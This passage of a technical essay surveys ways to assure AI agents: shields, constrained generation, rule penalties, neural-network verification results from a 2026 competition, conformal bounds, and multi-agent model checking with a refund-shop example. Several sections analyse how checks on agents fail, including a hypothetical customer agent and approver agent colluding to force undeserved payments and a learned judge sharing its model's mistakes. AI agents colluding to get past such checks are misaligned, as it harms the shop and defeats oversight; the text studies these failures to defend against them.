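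In robotics and reinforcement learning (training by reward), engineers call such a checker a shield. Renkhoff and colleagues describe some shields that replace an unsafe action after the network chooses it, and others that remove unsafe actions before it chooses. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, add that a shield can operate during training, when trial and error might cause harm. They stress that its guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. For example, a shield designed to stop a robot near people won't stop it if the camera fails to detect them.

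*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger system of this type, which the company MSBAI builds for engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks each consequential one against hard limits, using an SMT solver where constraints interact. The engine can block the action, switch to a fallback or call in a person. Validated physics software then makes the final decision. In one case a learned model gave a simulation a 90% chance of success, but the physics solver showed that it failed.

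GURU's success rate at operating ParaView, a program for displaying simulation results, rose from 55% to 75%. This isn't evidence that the rule checks helped, because the experiment varied the models' information and training. With full information about the program in its prompt, the base model succeeded in 82 of 150 attempts (three at each of 50 tasks). Adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained for one role) to the agent that turns planned steps into code raised this to 110. Adding a planning adapter and retrieval from a graph of facts about ParaView raised it to 112. The graph helped more when the prompt contained less information, raising successes from 0 to 37 when the prompt contained only the goal. Although the graph is symbolic, it gave the model information and did not restrict its actions.

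A better test of the rules comes from the company's earlier work on simulating airflow around aircraft. With the symbolic constraints, the simulation grid was fine enough to capture the air next to 98% of an aircraft's surface. Without them, that share fell to 85%. Removing either of two learned components lowered it more, by 23 and 18 points. The company has since changed its grid generator and has not repeated the test. The test also measures average quality, whereas a test of assurance would count the forbidden actions that the rules failed to block.

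GURU does not enforce every safety requirement either. When it controls teams of simulated aircraft, poor separation only adds a penalty to the objective that the controller minimises, so the controller can accept less separation to reduce other terms in that objective. For its planned reactor controller, the final physics check is still a research target.

### Restricting what a model can write

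A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities. In constrained generation, a program removes every token that could not lead to a permitted output, so developers can prove that any finished output has the required form. Agent-C extends this method to the order of an agent's tool calls. The required form doesn't ensure that a decision is correct, so an agent that approves receipts and can only write "approve" or "reject" can still approve a forged one.

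The restriction can even hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose that without it, the approver would write "unsure" 90% of the time, "approve" 6% and "reject" 4%. If the program removes "unsure" and rescales the rest, the approver writes "approve" 60% of the time. Marra and colleagues warn more generally that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can hurt performance. Here, the shop could add "refer to a person" to the permitted replies.

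### Training a rule into the weights

Developers can instead teach a network a rule by adding a penalty to the loss, the number that training reduces:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the rule matters. One version, semantic loss, uses −ln(p) as the penalty, where p is the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. For the payment rule above, p is 0.94 and the penalty is about 0.06. The penalty reaches zero only if the network gives no probability to paying an unapproved claim.

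After training, no symbolic part checks the network's actions before they affect the bank account, so this arrangement guarantees nothing about the next claim. Marra and colleagues describe this as the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it, since training can leave some violations in place if that improves predictions elsewhere. A shop that wants a guarantee must verify the trained network itself or add a check on its actions.

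Some systems also soften the rule by replacing true and false with degrees of truth. De Smet and De Raedt describe a version in which the truth of "A or B" is the sum of the two degrees, up to a maximum of 1. A rule that every refund needs a receipt or a manager's signature then counts as fully satisfied if "there is a receipt" and "a manager signed" are each half true, although a stricter reading would require at least one of them to be fully true.

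A network can also satisfy a rule while mislabelling the things the rule refers to, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both lead to the same decision, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights. The error shows when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. Similarly, a network that must label three images of digits so that the first two add up to the third can do so by labelling every image 0. Shortcuts also affect shields that rely on the network's labels, because the shield will apply its rule to mislabelled objects.

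### Extracting a readable program

Developers can also replace the network with a decision tree or short program that people can read. They run the network on many cases, record its choices, fit the tree or program to those choices, and verify the result. Researchers call this policy extraction, where "policy" means a learned way of choosing actions, not a set of permissions. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) lists symbolic representations of learned behaviour among the benefits of combining neural and symbolic methods, but describes the field as still at an early stage.

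Suppose a decision tree extracted from the approver accepts a claim only if there is a receipt, the purchase is less than 30 days old and the refund does not exceed the price. Only one path through the tree ends in approval, and it includes the price test. This proves that the tree never approves a refund larger than the price. An SMT solver can do the same check on a tree with thousands of paths.

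But the proof applies only to the tree. If the shop keeps running the network, and the two agree on 99% of 10,000 claims, the proof doesn't cover the network's decisions on the other 100, which may well be the unusual ones. If the shop runs the tree instead, the proof applies, but the shop loses any good decisions that the network would make and the tree doesn't. The tree also needs an input indicating whether there is a receipt, and if buyers send photographs, another network has to determine that from the images.

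### Three borderline cases

A language model that calls a calculator is neurosymbolic under the working definition. It also fits the type Kautz considered most promising, in which a network calls a symbolic engine as needed. The calculator computes correctly with whatever numbers it receives, but the model decides whether to call it, what to enter and what to report. Asked for 30% of £80, the model might enter 80 × 0.03 and offer the buyer £2.40 instead of £24.

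A model that can only output valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, also qualifies as neurosymbolic, because JSON's grammar is a set of explicit rules. The guarantee is modest but useful, since code can look up a claim in the ledger only if the claim number is where the code expects it. GURU's agents exchange JSON records, and Grosvenor and colleagues caution that a valid structure does not show that an action succeeded.

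Adding a second language model to judge the first does not make an agent neurosymbolic, since both are learned, unless ordinary code acts on the verdict. Even then, a proof could show only that no payment goes out without the judge's agreement. Suppose the approver and the judge each accept 5% of forged receipts. Then 0.25% of forgeries pass both if their mistakes are independent, and 5% do if they make the same mistakes. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a learned model and a learned checker can fail together if developers trained them on related data. A judge may still be worth having, because it can flag a suspicious story that no rule covers.

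### Does learning overtake built-in structure?

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but general methods that use growing computing power eventually do better. He drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, hand-written rules for agents may not be worth the effort.

ATA's results give him some support. On travel claims, Gemini-2.5-pro alone beat ATA when ATA used uncorrected rules. Letting the smaller Gemini model reason before answering raised its accuracy by 12 to 15 points across three kinds of insurance. With that gain, it beat ATA on dental claims, 91.5% to 88.64%.

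*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites evidence on the other side. On TRIP-Bench, a benchmark of long tasks, agents completed at most half of the easy tasks and under 10% of the hardest ones. Such results date quickly, and newer models may do much better. GURU's comparison with language models provides little evidence about the dispute. Its specialised model roughly tied with a fine-tuned Llama at predicting risky encounters in orbit, but that Llama had only about a billion parameters, and GURU's model was also a neural network.

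Few leading agents are purely neural. Marra and colleagues point out that frontier models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, in training and in use. Sutton could accept this, since he named search alongside learning as a method that scales. He objects to hand-written knowledge about a particular field.

Defenders of symbolic rules can reply that they want assurance, not a higher average score. R1 isn't a guess about which payments are good. It is a condition that the shop imposes, and a better model does not make it obsolete. I find no such defence for rules about how to do the task

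A list of the signs of a forged receipt is the kind of knowledge Sutton expected learning to overtake. A shop that used such a list to make the final decision might reject honest claims that a good model would have accepted.

Some advocates also claim benefits beyond assurance. Marra and colleagues hypothesise that explicit knowledge could let smaller models learn from less data and handle unfamiliar cases better. They cite encouraging results on structured tasks, such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data, but Sutton's argument applies directly to such claims about learning. Better learning helps assurance more than it competes with it. ATA's accuracy changed by 11 points depending on which model read the claims, so the same rules become more useful as models get better at supplying the facts.

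## Proving properties of a neural network

Rules around a network are only as reliable as the facts the network supplies, so developers also want to prove properties of the network itself. They can do this for small networks and narrowly stated properties. Language models are too large for current methods, and most properties people want from them, such as honesty, have no formal statement that a verifier could check.

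### The standard problem

A neural network verifier takes a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that f(x) meets the condition for every x in X.

Suppose the shop's approver uses a small network that takes four numbers for each claim: the price, the days since purchase, the buyer's past refunds, and another program's confidence that the receipt is genuine. The network outputs one score for "approve" and one for "refuse". The shop might require "refuse" to score higher whenever the price is above £500 and the confidence is below 0.1, whatever the other two numbers are. Too many possible claims meet those conditions to test one by one.

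The most studied property is local robustness, which requires the network to give an input's label to every slightly changed version of that input. For a photo, these versions might be all images whose colour values each differ from the photo's by at most 1/255.

### Why the search grows so quickly

Most networks in this research are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For a fixed pattern of which units are on (have a positive total) and which are off, the whole network is a linear function. Linear programming, a fast standard method, can then decide whether that pattern allows a counterexample. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

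A cleverer method might avoid going through the patterns, but probably not in every case. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found solutions quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems with no known fast method.

One of those problems is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A network can encode such a formula. For the clause "a or not b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only choice that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other seven. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The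 sum of all these terms is 0 exactly when the inputs make every clause true, so proving that the sum is always positive amounts to proving that no choice of values makes the formula true.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems built in much the same way. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the set can expose faulty verifiers. However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and networks trained for practical tasks may be much easier to verify.

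### Bounds and branches

A tiny network shows how verifiers avoid most of the search. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two units that both compute ReLU(x). Its output, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is always 0. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is at most 0.5.

The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges of values through the network. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their difference, y, lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This is true but doesn't prove the property, because the method doesn't track that both units receive the same x. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such over-approximation can be severe, but says these methods work well in practice.

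Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is positive, both units pass it on and y = x − x = 0. Otherwise both units output 0, so y = 0. The verifier has to keep the formula x − x after the split, since the ranges alone would again give −1 to 1.

Better tools therefore carry linear formulas through the network as well as ranges. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. This gives

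y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic. With α = ½, the x terms cancel and leave a bound of 0.5, which proves the property without a split. No slope gives a bound below 0.5, so proving that y is at most 0.4 requires a split.

Calculating limits layer by layer this way is called bound propagation. The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, adjusts slopes like α to tighten its bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it picks a unit, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and calculates new bounds for each. It drops a case once the bounds prove the property there, and splits the remaining cases further. This procedure, called branch and bound, saves work because many units stay on, or stay off, throughout the region and never have to be split. If only 10 of 300 units can switch, there are at most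 1,024 cases.

Reluplex instead extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a unit's input and output to be inconsistent (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). It then repairs the inconsistencies and splits a unit only when it has to.

Given enough time, methods that repeatedly split the problem into cases can prove or disprove any property of a ReLU network. For large networks, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers are usually sound but incomplete, so they may fail to prove a true property.

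### The aircraft networks

The field's historical test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers proposed replacing a large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

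The standard test uses ten properties. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Many of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds.

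These properties concern one advisory at a time. In flight, each advisory turns the aircraft, which changes the positions the network receives as its next input. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed this closed loop in 2022 by working backwards from collisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the networks of an early prototype failed to prevent a collision.

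An interaction can be unsafe even if the network responds correctly to each input. Suppose a shop proves that its network never approves a refund above £50 without a receipt. A customer's agent can split a £400 claim with no receipt into eight £50 claims, and the network may approve all of them without violating the proved property.

Proofs about closed loops are harder. *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* reports that, once agents contain neural networks, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system can reach a given state. Developers can still prove properties of small systems if they find an invariant or a steadily decreasing quantity. In the 2026 competition, two tools decided all 80 problems in a set about the stability of a simulated drone under a neural controller. But those problems model the drone's physics with a small neural network trained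 to approximate the real equations, so the proofs only cover the approximation. Nobody has even approximate equations for what a dishonest buyer's agent will do next in the refund system.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 competition. In the main track, it either proved the property or found a counterexample for 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The results below come from that track.

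| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Time limit | Decided by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence vectors) | 4,000 | Every vector in a box gets the right label | 20 seconds each | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advisories over ranges of positions and speeds | 116 seconds each | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image keep its label | 100 seconds each | 123 of 200 |
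| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image keep its label | 100 seconds each | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Changes to one pixel, several or all of them keep the label | 6 hours for the set | 18 of 18 |

The tool decided every problem for the largest network in the table but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, so parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only one pixel, which probably leaves most units unable to switch. The transformer problems also exclude cases that a basic verifier could prove easily. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. For example, they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, which compounds errors in the bounds.

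Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but I would not rely on that result. No other tool confirmed more than 123. The problems' designers removed most cases with known counterexamples and warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received penalties for ten results elsewhere in the competition.

Faulty verifiers are a practical concern because every proof they produce depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even alpha-beta-CROWN had one such result. Vibecheck had none and came second overall, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check. Rounding can also cause errors, because many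 verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, ordinary networks can label more than 95% of unaltered photos correctly. The competition used networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per colour value, which labelled about 84% correctly. Networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled about 57% correctly.

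### How far away language models are

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For a given text, the method tries to prove that small changes to the numbers representing the text inside the model cannot change the most likely next token. For changes of up to 0.002, it succeeded on 20 of 50 samples.

Those certificates are weaker than ordinary proofs. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that the experimenters tuned. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates at that setting were wrong. A factor of 2 produced no wrong certificates in 450 checks across GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence about the cases checked, but it doesn't prove that the method is sound. The changes are also so small that they probably don't turn any word into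 another, so we learn little from them about what happens if a buyer rephrases a claim.

GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2. Some open models released in 2025 have about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Leading companies generally don't publish the sizes of their best models. Verification has also scaled up quickly. In four years, Venus, a verifier developed at Imperial College London, went from handling networks of a few thousand units to handling networks of millions, including some that Boeing developed for landing assistance. Similar progress on transformers would narrow the gap between the models that can be verified and the largest models, but the vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers.

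A larger verifier would still have to deal with long answers. Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so it generates its answer in a closed loop like the aircraft's. If the approver writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its decision, a proof about one token covers very little of what could go wrong.

### Properties that nobody can write as a region

Even a verifier that could handle models of any size would need a formal statement of the property to prove. "The price is above £500" describes a region of inputs, but nobody has a formula for all the claims that describe a broken kettle, or for all the honest replies to them. Whether a reply is honest depends on what its words mean and on what the model represents as true, and neither is a range of output numbers. Similarly, researchers can't define the set of all photos of a cat, which is one reason they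 study small changes to one photo instead.

Local robustness is a poor substitute for correctness. A network that gives every image the label "cat" is perfectly robust.

The safeNLP problems in the table show how much researchers can prove about networks that process language. They concern two small networks that classify sentences. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical queries. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier then had to prove that the small network labels every point in the box correctly.

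The property was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although the designers had trained the networks to resist attacks inside such boxes. It's hard to say how serious these failures are, because a counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs for the other 418 boxes don't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box, or the language model that turns sentences into numbers. They also don't show that the chatbot answers truthfully once the network has recognised the question.

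Requirements about numbers are much easier to state, and current tools may be able to verify small networks like the shop's claim scorer. The competition's new specification format also allows requirements that compare two runs of the same network. The shop could use it to require that raising the confidence in a receipt, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the "approve" score. Translating less precise requirements into logic is a separate problem.

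### Statistical guarantees

If a proof is impossible, developers can settle for a probabilistic guarantee. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, offer this through conformal prediction, which NNV's developers say scales better to large networks than their exact methods do.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to estimate the value of returned goods from photos. The shop takes 999 past claims whose true values it knows, calculates how much the model overestimated each one, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The 990th error is £12. If the next claim comes from the same source as the past claims, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The chance that it is at most £12 is therefore at least 990 in 1,000, or 99%. With n past claims, the chance that the next error is at most the kth smallest past error is at least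 k/(n + 1).

This calculation doesn't depend on the model's internals, so it works for a model of any size. But it allows failures, and a shop that handles 1,000 such claims a day could overpay by more than £12 about ten times a day. As with testing, the 99% guarantee no longer holds once a fraudster learns which photos fool the model. The failures may also be concentrated in one type of claim. If jewellery makes up 1% of claims, the guarantee could hold even if the shop overpaid by hundreds of pounds on every piece.

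## Proving properties of a group of agents

Suppose the shop runs two payment agents and has proved that neither ever pays out more than £500 a day. The shop's limit on total payments is also £500 a day. If each agent pays £500, both proofs remain correct, but the shop has paid £1,000 and exceeded its limit.

The two proofs do not show that the shop stays within its limit, because each covers one agent's payments and the limit applies to their sum. If x ≤ 500 and y ≤ 500, x + y can still be as high as 1,000. Giving each agent a limit of £250 would solve this, but an agent that had spent its £250 would have to turn claims away even if the other still had money. The agents could instead check a shared total before paying, which would let either of them use the full £500. But a proof about one agent would then also have to account for how the other might change the total between the check and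 the payment.

### State explosion

The direct approach is to model the whole group and check every joint state, meaning every combination of the agents' individual states. Ten agents with 20 states each have 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10¹³. A checker that examined a million per second would need about four months. An eleventh agent would raise that to six and a half years. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

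Many checkers avoid listing states one by one by using binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which store a set of states as a compressed network of yes-or-no questions, so one question, such as "is claim 7 paid?", can cover billions of states. This works well if the system has a regular structure, but it does not remove the worst case. Dantas and colleagues note that checking temporal properties takes polynomial time for a single agent but is PSPACE-complete for several agents, measured by the size of their separate descriptions. All known methods for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time.

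An LLM agent has far more than 20 states because its next message can depend on everything it has read. Any model small enough to check has to leave out most of what the agent has read.

### What a coalition can force

R4 concerns what the customer agent and the approver could achieve together, which alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-time temporal logic*, treat the system as a game. In each state every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines the next state. A strategy tells an agent which action to pick after each history of the game. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in A have strategies that together make φ true whatever the other agents do. R4 becomes

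¬⟨⟨customer, approver⟩⟩ ◇ undeserved

where "undeserved" is true once the shop has made an undeserved payment.

Suppose the payment agent's program pays every approved claim. To test R4, a checker works backwards from the states in which an undeserved payment has happened. It adds every state from which the coalition can pick actions that lead into this set, whatever the others do, and repeats this until it finds no more. In this example, it first adds "false claim approved", because the program will pay. Then it adds "false claim filed", because the approver can approve it, and finally the starting state, because the customer agent can file a false claim. So the coalition can force an undeserved payment, and R4 is false. According to *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023), most ATL checkers try to build a winning strategy as they search, so a failed check can also show developers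 how the fraud would work.

To make R4 true, the shop needs evidence outside the control of either coalition member. For example, the payment agent could wait for a courier to scan the returned kettle. If the courier is outside the coalition and scans only parcels that arrive, the backward search never reaches the starting state. The proof would not cover a buyer who sends back a brick instead of the kettle, unless the model distinguishes between the two.

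ATL's definition of forcing is also stricter than the shop might expect, because the coalition must be certain to succeed. Suppose the payment code picks one claim in ten at random for an audit that always catches false claims. The coalition can't be certain of avoiding the audit, so R4 is true even though nine out of ten false claims succeed. To limit how often fraud succeeds, the shop would need a version of the logic that includes probabilities. It could also try to prove the stronger property that no sequence of actions by any agents leads to an undeserved payment.

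### When a checker can find the answer

Alur and colleagues showed that the backward search's running time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions and with the length of the formula. But the states are joint states, so state explosion remains. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) reports that if developers describe the game with a compact program instead of a list of states, checking ATL is EXP-complete, which means it takes exponential time in the worst case.

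ATL also restricts which formulas developers can write, since each temporal operator must directly follow a coalition operator. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the approver and the payment agent can ensure that every claim eventually gets an answer:

⟨⟨approver, payment⟩⟩ □(filed → ◇ answered)

Here a single strategy must satisfy both "always" and "eventually", which requires the richer language ATL\*. Checking ATL\* is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

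The difficulty also depends on what the agents see and remember. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) compares the main cases for games given as lists of states.

| What agents see | What they remember | ATL | ATL\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | Polynomial time | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Everything | Nothing | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
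| Part of the state | Nothing | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | Everything | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP-complete problems. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Dantas and colleagues consider the bottom row the realistic one for LLM agents, which do not see each other's internal reasoning. Alur and colleagues announced the undecidability result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and others repeated it for years without a published proof. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) then published one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

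Any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can be converted into a game with three agents in which agents 1 and 2 can keep the statement "ok" true forever exactly if the machine never halts. Agent 3's choices split the game into different runs. Some runs represent cells of the machine's memory, and others pass information between neighbouring cells. Agents 1 and 2 each see too little to tell certain neighbouring runs apart, so each must act the same way in the runs it cannot distinguish. This links the cells, and the agents can keep "ok" true only by reproducing the machine's computation step by step. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts, so none can decide for every game of this kind whether agents 1 and 2 can keep "ok" true forever.

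R4 also concerns a coalition of two agents out of three, so having few agents does not avoid the problem. But the result rules out only a method that works for every game, so a particular refund system may still be easy to check.

### Limiting what agents see or remember

One way to restore decidability is to consider only memoryless strategies, in which an agent's action depends only on what it currently observes. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, which guesses a strategy for the coalition, deletes the transitions that the strategy never uses, and checks whether every remaining run has the required property. There may be many strategies to consider, since an agent with 20 possible observations and three actions has 3²⁰ memoryless strategies, about 3.5 billion.

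The restriction excludes agents that count, keep to a schedule or treat a repeated request differently from the original. Suppose a claim approved on first submission goes to a person who catches false claims, but a claim approved on appeal goes straight to the payment agent. The approver sees the same form both times, so a memoryless approver must refuse both times or approve both times. The coalition therefore cannot force an undeserved payment, and the checker reports that R4 is true. An approver with memory can refuse the claim and then approve the appeal, so the coalition can force the payment.

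*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that the problem is decidable if agents have a fixed amount of memory, but undecidable for three or more agents if their memory can be any finite size. A language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, has a fixed size. But a window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so decidability here has little practical value.

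Another exception allows agents to remember everything. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is decidable for games with hierarchical observation, in which the agents can be ranked so that each one sees everything the next one sees. The refund agents don't fit this pattern if only the customer agent knows whether the kettle broke and only the approver knows the buyer's fraud score.

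For R4, the shop can avoid most of these difficulties by overestimating the coalition and checking a model in which the customer agent and the approver see everything. These better-informed agents can use any strategy the real ones can, so if they cannot force an undeserved payment, neither can the real agents. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) notes that memory makes no difference to ATL when agents see everything, so the fast backward search also covers a coalition that remembers everything.

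This can cause false alarms. If the payment code decides in advance which claims to audit, agents that see the list can wait for a claim that isn't on it. The checker then reports that R4 fails, even though the real agents cannot see the list. The alarm may still be useful to the shop, since it shows that unaudited false claims get paid. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) develops a related approach that gives upper and lower bounds where an exact answer would take too much computation.

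The shortcut is unsafe for abilities that the shop *wants* its agents to have. The approver and the payment agent might be able to answer every claim if both see the whole system, but not if each sees only part of it.

### What recent tools can handle

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, present a checker for the whole of ATL\*, which they describe as the first of its kind. It uses BDDs and assumes that agents see everything. They ran it on an ordinary desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

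In a test where agents control a counter and every run eventually ends, ATL\*AS checked a model with over 3 million states in under an hour and a half. A version that listed the states individually took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. Five agents with 20 states each have 3.2 million joint states, so the group of ten is still far too large to check at this rate. A counter is also very regular, so it probably suits BDDs better than a group of dissimilar agents would.

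Runs that can continue forever are harder to check. In a test with six processes competing for one resource, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds on a model with only 257 states, while an older tool took about 17 hours. Long formulas are also hard to check. On a model with about 1,000 states, the running time rose steadily up to 11 nested conditions and exponentially after that. At 19 conditions, every program that ATL\*AS uses to translate formulas into automata ran out of resources.

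The tool's most realistic test has an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. The checker handled versions with over a million states in under an hour. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also calculated the smallest budget the defenders needed to ensure that the attacker could not keep control of a server. This budget ranged from 10 to 14 units, depending on how the defenders judged suspicious activity.

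I would treat these budgets as lower estimates. Real defenders cannot see everything the attacker does, so the model allows each defender only the responses that fit its current level of suspicion. But the choice among those responses can still depend on facts a real defender would not know. Overestimating the agents' knowledge can therefore produce a false guarantee that they have an ability the shop wants.

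### Assume-guarantee contracts

Assume-guarantee contracts avoid building the joint model by letting developers check each agent separately. For R1, the method has four steps:

1. Write a contract for the payment agent. Assuming that an approval appears in the ledger only after the approver has approved the claim, the payment agent never pays an unapproved claim.
2. Replace the rest of the system with a small model that can do anything the assumption allows, and check the payment agent against it.
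3. Prove that the rest of the system satisfies the assumption. For example, the ledger might accept approvals only from the approver.
4. Combine the results. The assumption is true, and the payment agent keeps its guarantee whenever the assumption is true, so R1 holds for the group.

Checking each agent separately against an assumption about the others can save a lot of work. If a five-state assumption is enough for each of ten 20-state agents, the ten checks cover 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 combined states, while checking all the agents together would cover 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. Finding the right assumption is hard. If it is too weak, the payment agent fails its check, and if it is too strong, the other agents cannot satisfy it.

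The method gets more complicated when agents rely on each other. Suppose the two payment agents share a running total, and each pays only if the new total would be at most £500. Each agent guarantees that it will keep the total within the limit if the other has done so. These two guarantees alone do not prove that either agent keeps the total within the limit, because both guarantees would still hold if neither agent did.

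If the agents take turns, however, induction avoids the circularity, because each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier. The total starts at £0. If it is within the limit after n steps, the agent that moves next keeps it there, so it is still within the limit after n + 1 steps.

If the agents act at the same time, each can read a total of £0 and pay £500. Each guarantee depends on what the other agent does in the same step, so the induction fails. Developers can repair the induction by having each agent check and update the total in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

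Induction does not work for circular promises about liveness. The approver and the customer agent each waited for the other to mention the documents, and both kept their promises, because neither promise required anyone to act first. One agent has to make an unconditional promise instead, such as requesting documents within a day of receiving a claim.

Dantas and colleagues list contracts between LLM agents as a research direction. One obstacle is that a contract needs a guarantee from each agent, and a language model comes with none. The code around the model would have to provide the guarantees, for example with a timer that sends the request if the approver has not sent it.

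### Proofs for any number of agents

A shop that adds payment agents during busy periods needs a proof that covers every possible group size. Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for any number of agents that run the same program. The problem is undecidable in general, but sometimes there is a cutoff, a group size for which checking all groups up to that size is enough to settle the question for every size.

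Developers have to prove that a number is a cutoff. Suppose each payment agent can pay out £100 a day and the shop's daily limit is £500. Groups of one to five agents stay within the limit, but a group of six can exceed it. A developer who stopped checking at five would wrongly conclude that groups of any size stay within the limit.

*Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* explains that, in its models, a cutoff always exists and can be calculated if all the agents move in step. If agents also communicate one-to-one with their environment, the known methods need further conditions, such as that the environment never blocks an exchange when there is only one agent. Systems without a cutoff often contain cycles, and how many times these can repeat depends on the exact number of agents. Researchers have used cutoffs in the tool MCMAS-P to verify methods that robot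 swarms use to gather or search for objects, whatever the size of the swarm.

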